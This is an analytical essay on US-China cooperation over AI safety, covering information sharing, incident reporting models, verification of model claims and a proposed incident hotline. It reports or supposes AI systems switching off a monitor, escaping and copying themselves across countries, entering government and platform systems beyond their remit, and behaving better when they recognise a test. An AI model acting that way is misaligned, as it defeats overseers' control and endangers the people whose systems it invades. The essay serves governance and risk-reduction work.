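Sheehan's test for sharing information is whether it helps safety much more than capability. By this test, Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable". The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure either number with that precision, and the receiver may respond to a safer model by using it more. If a technique cuts the risk of each use by a quarter but the receiver uses the model a third more often, the total risk is unchanged (0.75 × 1.33 ≈ 1).

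RAND worries that sharing safety technology could speed up China's AI development, just as seatbelts and brakes let a driver go faster. It would mostly avoid technical subjects and discuss risk management and incident reporting instead. RAND argues that even a few months' delay could matter if Chinese researchers will discover the same techniques anyway.

The two positions differ less in practice than they appear to, because Sheehan would also limit the exchange to general approaches if the technical details seemed too risky. On both views, Americans also have something to learn from China. China requires companies to register and test many models, and RAND notes that all three Chinese AI regulations at the time included some form of incident reporting. Sheehan adds that future advances in safety may come from China, in which case an American refusal to exchange lessons would seem less wise.

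### Locks on nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States was safer if a rogue Soviet officer could not start a war. The early locks were also simple enough that Americans could explain them without revealing how American weapons worked.

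Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied this and later cases in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He argues that how hard a safety technology is to share depends on how complex it is. One engineer can explain a simple lock to another, who can then build one. More advanced safety systems depend on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by working on something and find hard to write down. Passing that on requires long, close work together, during which both sides may reveal things about their weapons. Scientists are unlikely to get permission for this unless they already trust each other.

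RAND similarly concludes that earlier contact between experts helped the Americans and Soviets cooperate on these locks, while the lack of it held back cooperation with China and Pakistan. American officials had another reason to refuse Pakistan, since better locks might encourage it to keep its weapons closer to launch.

Some AI safety knowledge is easy to explain, such as the rule that two people must approve a model's internet access. How to train a model so that it does not learn to deceive its testers is much harder to teach, because the useful knowledge includes failed experiments, odd results and judgements about which warning signs matter. An American team that taught this properly to a Chinese one would reveal a good deal about how it trains models.

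Nuclear security has offered a middle course. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes technical work that Stanford University did with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, partly on protection against nuclear terrorism. The work built on relationships that scientists from the two countries had formed over many years. Official cooperation has since collapsed, but according to NTI (2026), experts met again in July 2026 at a training centre outside Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

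Those experts could work on keeping nuclear material away from terrorists without showing each other a warhead. The nearest AI equivalent is keeping criminals from stealing a model. But Americans also regard China as a likely thief of their models, and a detailed account of how a model is protected would help a thief steal it.

### How pilots report their mistakes

In October 1974 a United Airlines flight narrowly avoided an accident. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) heard about it, but according to NASA (2017), there was no system for sharing the pilot's experience with TWA and other airlines. That December TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

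The FAA started a reporting programme the following year, but it is also the agency that punishes pilots, who had little reason to confess to it. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power over them, to collect the reports. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* set out how the system works:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA an account of a mistake or a hazard.
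2. Two analysts read it within five working days. They pass reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.
3. If other flights are in danger, NASA removes the names and alerts whoever can fix the problem.
4. An analyst may telephone the sender for more detail. NASA then returns the part of the form that carries the sender's name, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy.
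5. NASA adds the most useful reports to a public database without identifying details, and destroys the originals.

NASA says it removes the names of companies as well as people (NASA, 2021). The returned slip also protects the pilot from a fine or licence suspension if the FAA learns of the violation some other way, though the FAA may still record the violation. This protection applies only if the pilot reported within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years, and if the mistake was unintentional and did not involve a crime, an accident or incompetence.

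By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. The FAA says that NASA has never breached confidentiality. NASA cannot order anyone to act on its alerts, but people often act on them. After an alert about confusing taxiway markings in Los Angeles, for instance, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the edge of the runway.

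### Nuclear operators after Chernobyl

The 1986 Chernobyl disaster also followed a warning that had not reached the right people in a usable form. Three years earlier, engineers at another Soviet plant had noticed that lowering the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly increase its power. The operators at Chernobyl did not understand this danger when they pressed the shutdown button.

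In May 1989, during the Cold War, nuclear companies from East and West met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Its members are the companies that run the plants, not their governments. It has a head office in London and regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

Members report significant events at their plants, and the association shares the lessons with the others. It also organises peer reviews, in which a team of experienced people from other operators spends a few weeks at a plant, watches the staff at work, questions them and compares what it sees with the industry's best practice. The team tells the plant's managers what to improve, and reviewers return later to check progress. The association keeps the findings from the public so that staff will speak openly.

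Membership in the association does not guarantee safety. The company that ran the Fukushima plant in Japan was a member when a tsunami caused meltdowns there in 2011. The association had concentrated on how well people operated their plants. After the accident, it paid more attention to emergency planning and plant design, and reviewed plants more often.

### Would AI companies and governments join?

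The aviation system would be hard to copy directly for AI. NASA receives hundreds of reports every working day, so one without a name could have come from almost anyone. Only a handful of companies build frontier models. If the details of an incident fit three of them, an outsider has a one-in-three chance of guessing which one it was, and a rival's engineers could probably do better. Removing more details would hide the company's identity but might leave too little for others to learn from the incident.

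Pilots also report because the FAA has promised not to punish them. No single authority could make that promise to both American and Chinese engineers, and a Chinese engineer who reported to a foreign office might break China's secrecy law. A more realistic plan is for each country to collect reports from its own companies and exchange only the lessons. Officials in Beijing would learn, for example, that an unnamed American AI agent had switched off its monitor, with enough detail to look for the same behaviour in Chinese systems. Each government could hold back embarrassing cases, as it could under any arrangement.

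The nuclear association needs companies to let outsiders in, although it does not need anonymity. Nuclear operators can accept this because they mostly sell electricity in separate markets, but OpenAI and Alibaba could lose customers to a rival whose engineers had toured their laboratories. American officials, already worried about copying, would object too.

AI companies, like nuclear plant operators, have some reason to fear each other's accidents. A disaster at one nuclear plant turns voters against all of them, and a disaster with one company's model could bring strict laws for every developer. Careful companies therefore have a reason to help careless ones. Companies might accept a narrow review by retired engineers or specialists from a third country. The reviewers would check how a company responds to a bad test result and who has the authority to stop a training run, and they would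 not need access to the model.

American companies could start by sharing safety information with each other, Chinese companies could do the same, and the two groups could compare methods later. Even that would take unusual foresight, since the two older systems came only after a crash and a reactor fire.

### Checking a claim without seeing the model

Claims are easiest to check when the receiver can test them on its own systems. If an American company says that a certain kind of prompt defeats safeguards, Chinese engineers can quickly try it on their own models. They don't have to trust the Americans, although a careful team would run the prompt on an isolated computer in case it was a trap. They can check a new testing method in the same way. This is especially important for anonymous lessons from incidents, because a receiver who can reproduce the behaviour does not need to know who reported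 it.

Claims about the sender's own model are harder. One approach is to bring the model and the test together on a computer that neither side fully controls:

1. The company records a digital fingerprint of its model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The tester loads secret questions onto a locked computer, and the company loads the model.
3. The computer checks the fingerprint, runs the test and releases only the score.
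4. It then erases everything else.

A secure environment can let a tester evaluate a company's AI model without seeing the model or showing the company the test questions. Bucknall and colleagues cite early trials of secure environments that keep test data private. They also discuss audits whose results outsiders could verify, and ways to confirm that a company trained a model on a particular set of data. Some of these methods use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. These proofs need so much computing that they remain difficult to use on very large models.

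A secret test could help check a company's claim about its model. Suppose the company says the model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, but the tester suspects the real figure is 95%. The tester asks 300 questions and will accept the claim if the model complies with no more than six. The model will pass about 97% of the time if the company is right, but less than 1% of the time if the tester is right.

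Rare failures are much harder to find. If a model fails badly once in 100,000 tasks, testers would need about 300,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Secrecy and a fingerprint don't solve either problem.

Whoever builds the inspection equipment could also hide a flaw in it that lets cheating go undetected. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the equipment in public and paying people to find flaws. They point to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution. An AI inspection could likewise use instruments that both sides had approved and that recorded only the agreed information.

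A report that a model escaped last Tuesday is harder still to check, because the event is over. A company could deposit fingerprints of its computer logs with a third party every day. The company could later show selected logs to an investigator, who could use the fingerprints to confirm that nobody had changed them since. But this would not prove that the logs were accurate in the first place.

Some promises can't be checked by any of these means. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel considers the agreement unenforceable because it depended on intent, which neither side trusts the other to judge. Governments would do better to exchange claims about events and test results.

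Conversation can provide a weaker check. Sheehan argues that Americans should not simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk seriously, but can usually tell whether the officials have thought about it by asking a few detailed questions. An official who can explain how testers noticed a failure and what they tried next has probably dealt with one, though this is evidence of competence rather than good faith.

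The largest gap in testing is that a company can submit one model and keep a more dangerous one to itself. Inspectors would have to account for the company's advanced chips and what it had used them for to rule this out. Methods for doing so are at an early stage, and inspectors inside a data centre might also learn about its hardware and security. Until those methods improve, a test can show that a particular model is safer than the company's rivals feared, but not that it is the company's most powerful one.

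## Warning a rival of an AI incident

Two governments can spend months agreeing on how to test a model, but if an AI agent escapes and starts copying itself onto computers in other countries, they may have only hours to tell each other what it is. Tsinghua CISS warns that when major powers distrust each other this deeply, one could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation. The United States and China have had hotlines, the obvious remedy, for decades, but have not always been able to use them.

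### Calls that China did not take

The United States and China have the Beijing-Washington hotline and the Defense Telephone Link, which dates from 2008 and connects their defence ministries. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, describes how both lines performed in four crises.

| Crisis | Line | What happened |
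|---|---|---|
| American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | Beijing-Washington hotline | Calls went unanswered |
| A US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island, 2001 | Beijing-Washington hotline | Calls went unanswered |
| House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, 2022 | Defense Telephone Link | China left it dormant |
| A Chinese balloon crossed the United States, 2023 | Defense Telephone Link | China left it dormant |

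Part of the explanation is that the defence link requires 48 hours' notice for a call, so it suits planned conversations better than emergencies.

Politics probably matters more. China never formally suspended the defence link in 2022, but it cancelled several other military dialogues in protest at Pelosi's visit, and Karson and Koh say this made the link effectively unusable. Refusing a call is an easy, reversible protest that the other government notices at once, but a government is most likely to want to protest during the kind of crisis the line is for.

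Officials may also lack the authority to answer. Anything a duty officer says on a call in a crisis might commit the government before its leaders have agreed on a position, so it is safer for the officer not to answer. Karson and Koh want the Chinese end of an AI line to pass warnings to technical staff without first sending them up the political chain.

Governments may be more likely to answer calls about AI incidents than this record suggests. In all four crises, both governments soon knew what had happened, even if they disputed why, so a call could offer little except an apology or a complaint. A government that knows how to recognise and stop a runaway AI agent can offer information its rival needs that day, so even an angry rival has a selfish reason to answer.

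### What the governments have said about the new channel

Bessent proposed the channel in New York, saying he wanted the two leading AI powers to be less opaque to each other (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). The next day, Beijing had still not said whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), but by the end of that week it had.

Bessent added at a gala in New York on 10 November that either government should be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Taken literally, this does not cover every case. A criminal in a third country might be running a Chinese model that anyone can download, or nobody might yet know whose model is responsible. The injured country may also notice the problem first, so the channel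 would be much more useful if governments could use it to ask about incidents as well as report them.

A week later, EconoTimes found no public details about who would staff the channel, what incidents governments should report or what either side should do after an alert. It also cited Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria for giving notice, one country could misread the other's technical fault as an attack.

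The Chinese side seems to have similar gaps in mind. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state media, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What China and the US will discuss about AI in November") after the Washington summit. People involved in the Chinese negotiations told it that time had been very short in September, so the two governments planned to take up specific problems in November. The account lists what it thinks they should settle:

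- what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control;
- which incidents a government must report, and how quickly;
- what information it must share;
- what happens if it does not report.

It is also unclear which ministries are in charge. Bessent's Treasury leads for the United States, according to *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry said the first AI dialogue took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, and promised to follow up through the same mechanism, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Beijing Daily reports that when a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry on 8 October when the dialogue would next meet and whether senior officials would attend, spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible department.

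Bessent and He Lifeng meet often and have their leaders' attention, which helps get a channel approved. But finance and commerce officials are an odd choice to take an urgent overnight call about a computer intrusion, and a channel attached to trade talks could close during the next tariff dispute. Asia Society warns that unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise action, the leaders' backing "produces a channel rather than a process".

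There has been little news since the Shenzhen summit. AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks on 20 November does not mention the incident channel. Four days later, in the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for November. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the channel is open. Abiri calls the channel a good first step but notes that it helps only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

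The US and Chinese militaries have made faster progress on their own communication lines. Their working group on crisis communication met for the fourth time on 2 and 3 November in Washington, according to Global Times. The Chinese summary of the meeting does not mention AI.

### The Institute's proposal

Karson and Koh published their design as a preview of a longer report, before the September agreement. They want a channel that is small enough to agree on quickly:

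- **Bilateral.** The United States and China lead in frontier AI, and more parties would bring more competing agendas.
- **Voluntary.** Neither government would take on an enforceable duty or gain an advantage over the other.
- **Technical.** The channel would carry facts about malfunctions, loss of control, theft by outsiders and misuse by non-state actors. It would not carry accusations, intelligence or general arguments about AI policy.
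- **Civilian.** Karson and Koh think military lines are especially likely to go quiet in a political dispute.
- **In routine use.** Staff would exchange information regularly when nothing is wrong.

They also propose that both governments formally recognize the channel and be able to renew it and later widen it. Three tiers would determine when each side uses the channel and how it works in each case. The preview does not define the tiers, but a channel that handles both routine exchanges and emergencies would need at least one faster process for emergencies.

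Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department could run the American side of the channel with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI developers. The State Department already hosts the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges messages with Moscow. That center's director is a State Department official and its deputy is a military officer. An AI version could have a diplomat as director and a deputy from the AI standards center. In Beijing, the Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, which supervises safety assessments of models before release. The regulator could also lead, since it has the technical staff.

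These pairings make more sense than Treasury and Commerce because each would include someone who can deliver a message and someone who can understand it. Bessent could keep the dialogue and hand the incident channel to others.

Routine use may be the best idea in the proposal. Engineers who exchange a test message every week will find wrong telephone numbers and ambiguous translations before a real incident. They will also learn what a normal message from the other side looks like. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes a similar case for a "habit of talking". If one side stops sending its weekly message, the other knows before an emergency that it needs another route.

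The case for civilian hosts is weaker than it looks because the hotline that failed in 1999 and 2001 was not the military one. Beijing may be slower to give up a line between regulators than one between generals, but no US-China line has yet proved immune, as Karson and Koh acknowledge.

Governments could disagree over whether reporting should be voluntary. Yuyuan Tantian says the arrangement must be more than a verbal promise and needs constraints on governments that fail to report, whereas Karson and Koh avoid enforceable commitments. Karson and Koh's position is more practical, because punishing a government for silence would require proof that it knew about the incident, and arguing over that proof could wreck the channel. A deadline without a penalty might satisfy both positions. If the deadline were 24 hours, a government that reported after three days would be expected to explain the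 delay.

Karson and Koh worry that China might demand concessions in return for taking part. They think the best protection is for both governments to see the danger as roughly equal, and they find some evidence that this is happening. Anthropic's Mythos alarmed people in both countries, and China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Similarly, Lim and Kok quote Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua as saying that the mechanism does not need strategic trust because it rests on "shared vulnerabilities".

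### What would count as an incident?

Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less reliable.

Two cases from the summer show how much the wording matters. In June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Lim and Kok report that in July about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

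The Australian case would fall well short of the Institute's threshold, and the Hugging Face attack might too, since it did not obviously call for a large-scale emergency response. Both might qualify under Bessent's September wording, which covers incidents that could affect national security. An official could reasonably see a model inside a foreign government's computers as a security matter even if it did no damage.

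A high threshold keeps the emergency line clear, but it could also exclude events that warn of something worse. The routine exchanges could cover those. Washington might tell Beijing the following week how the agents had got into Hugging Face and what would have stopped them, without an urgent call to a minister.

Governments can also only report what they know. Karson and Koh concede that both countries' systems for collecting incident reports from their own companies are underdeveloped, but they would open the channel anyway because building those systems could take too long. That seems right, although the channel would at first depend on companies voluntarily reporting their own incidents.

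### One runaway agent, hour by hour

A hypothetical incident makes it easier to compare the routes for a warning. An American company is testing an AI agent that can find weaknesses in software. The agent escapes and begins copying itself to computers in the United States, China, Singapore and Germany. Nobody ordered this, but Chinese security teams see American software breaking into Chinese companies.

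The times and numbers that follow are assumptions. The agent escapes at hour 0. The company's engineers notice at hour 6, and by hour 8 they understand enough to describe it. By then the agent has reached 100 computers, and the number doubles every four hours. The warning can then take four routes.

On the **official line**, the company's lawyers need four hours to approve telling the US government, which takes another six to check the facts and clear a message. Delivery takes an hour. Chinese engineers test the warning for five hours, and their government needs four more to send a reply.

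If the warning goes **directly from company to company**, the American company's lawyers take six hours to review it for export controls and legal liability. Its engineers then send it to a large Chinese cloud company, whose staff take three hours to check it and another two to answer.

If the US government sends the message through a **neutral state**, it finishes clearing it at the same hour as it would for the official line. The neutral state's foreign ministry then needs six hours to receive the message, decide what to do and deliver it in Beijing. The reply takes three hours longer to come back than it would on the official line.

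A **multilateral system** sends one warning to every member at once. US officials spend two more hours on clearance because they are describing the agent's methods to dozens of governments instead of one. The officials remove some details, so the Chinese engineers need two more hours to check the warning.

| Hour at which | Official line | Company to company | Neutral state | Multilateral system |
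|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sender has cleared the warning | 18 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| It reaches China | 19 | 15 | 24 | 21 |
| Chinese engineers have checked it | 24 | 18 | 29 | 28 |
| A reply reaches the sender | 28 | 20 | 36 | 32 |
| **Computers infected when the warning reaches China** | about 670 | about 340 | 1,600 | about 950 |

Going through the neutral state adds five hours, during which the number of infected computers more than doubles. A delay of this size is plausible for an experienced intermediary, since the Swiss completed a full exchange between Washington and Tehran within a day in 2020. A new intermediary would probably be slower.

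On the official line, however, clearance by lawyers and officials takes ten of the 11 hours between understanding the problem and warning China. If the company and the government had agreed in advance on a standard form with fields that need no debate, they could clear the warning in two hours. It would then reach China at hour 11, when the agent would have infected about 170 computers. With the same form, even the neutral state could deliver the warning at hour 16, three hours earlier than the official line could without the form. Governments would gain more from agreeing on the wording in advance than from finding the best channel.

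They could also send the warning in two parts. The first might say only that an American system is spreading, that nobody intended it, and that technical details will follow in four hours. The second would give the agent's digital fingerprint, the addresses it uses and a way to stop it. Karson and Koh suggest that the two governments base a common template on existing incident databases and an OECD reporting framework.

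Chinese engineers can check the second message on their own machines, but they cannot check the first message's claim that nobody intended the incident. The Institute's design keeps questions of blame out of the channel so that it doesn't become a place for accusations, but Chinese leaders will ask about blame first. The technical facts can indirectly support the claim that the incident was unintended, for example if they show that the agent breaks into American hospitals as readily as Chinese ones.

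### The speed of the company route

Direct contact between companies is the fastest route in the table and may be the best one for cleaning infected computers. The engineers speak the same technical language, and some have met at events such as Singapore's.

But the Chinese authorities, not the cloud company, decide whether China is under attack. The company would have to tell them, and they would have a second-hand account from a foreign firm and no assurance from Washington. The company's staff might also break China's secrecy law by replying with details of the damage. The American company might be writing to a firm that the US government has accused of copying American models. In the worst case, the cloud company quietly cleans its servers while a ministry that hasn't heard about the warning prepares to retaliate.

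The two routes work better together. Companies could exchange fingerprints and remedies while the governments exchanged assurances, provided both governments had approved contact between the companies in advance.

### When a detour saves time

If a dispute over Taiwan had closed the AI channel a month before the agent escaped, only the defence link would remain, and it requires 48 hours' notice. Even if US officials requested a call as soon as they had cleared the warning, the warning would reach China through that link at hour 66 at the earliest, whereas the neutral state would still deliver it at hour 24. By hour 66, at the assumed rate, the agent would have infected more than two million computers, although a real one would probably run out of vulnerable machines first.

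The US embassy in Beijing could deliver a warning directly, so using a neutral state is worth the delay mainly if Chinese officials have been told not to receive American diplomats, or if receiving them would look like backing down. A technical bulletin from Singapore would let Beijing accept the warning without appearing to forgive the United States.

Singapore would have another advantage in this case because the agent is on its computers too. Its engineers could study the same software, compare it with the American account and tell Beijing whether the two matched. Unlike most of the historical go-betweens, Singapore would have evidence of its own. Singapore could report what the agent had done, though not what anyone at the American company had meant it to do.

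A go-between may also help when a company is afraid of blame. If the company's lawyers spend two days discussing lawsuits and share prices, the official warning cannot go out before hour 56, however good the line is. A technical institute in a neutral country could accept a report without naming the company. If the lawyers agreed to that in four hours, and the institute checked the fingerprint in four more and forwarded the report within another hour, both Washington and Beijing would have it by hour 17.

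Washington would have to consent to this beforehand, because no company would want to tell Singapore about an American accident before telling the White House. The company would not stay anonymous for long, because so few companies build such agents, but even a day could be enough because the fingerprint would already be in use.

### CATALINK and the other countries

None of the bilateral routes would warn Germany. If an agent spreads through several countries, all of them have reason to want the alert, and some might also misread the intrusion.

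The Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly and her colleagues work, has a project called CATALINK to build a "resilient global communications system" that would help prevent conflicts from starting or escalating. Resilience could matter a great deal if an AI agent had damaged ordinary networks, including the ones that carry diplomats' messages. It would not have helped in the four crises between 1999 and 2023, when China did not want to talk. A multilateral line would also need enough members, and people on duty in each capital who could judge a technical warning.

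A warning system that includes more countries might suit China, which prefers to govern AI through the UN. According to Xinhua, its Foreign Ministry repeated that preference on 28 September and also offered to keep talking to Washington. Yuyuan Tantian also wants more countries to have a voice. Karson and Koh would start with two countries and leave room to add others, which is probably quicker. Until others join, Washington could warn Beijing first and send a shorter notice to other affected governments an hour or two later.

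If the warning goes out by several routes at once, Beijing might hear from the State Department, a Chinese cloud company and Singapore within the same afternoon, each with slightly different figures, and conclude that three agents were loose or that somebody was lying. The company could avoid this by giving the incident a reference number at hour 8 and asking everyone who passes on the warning to include it.
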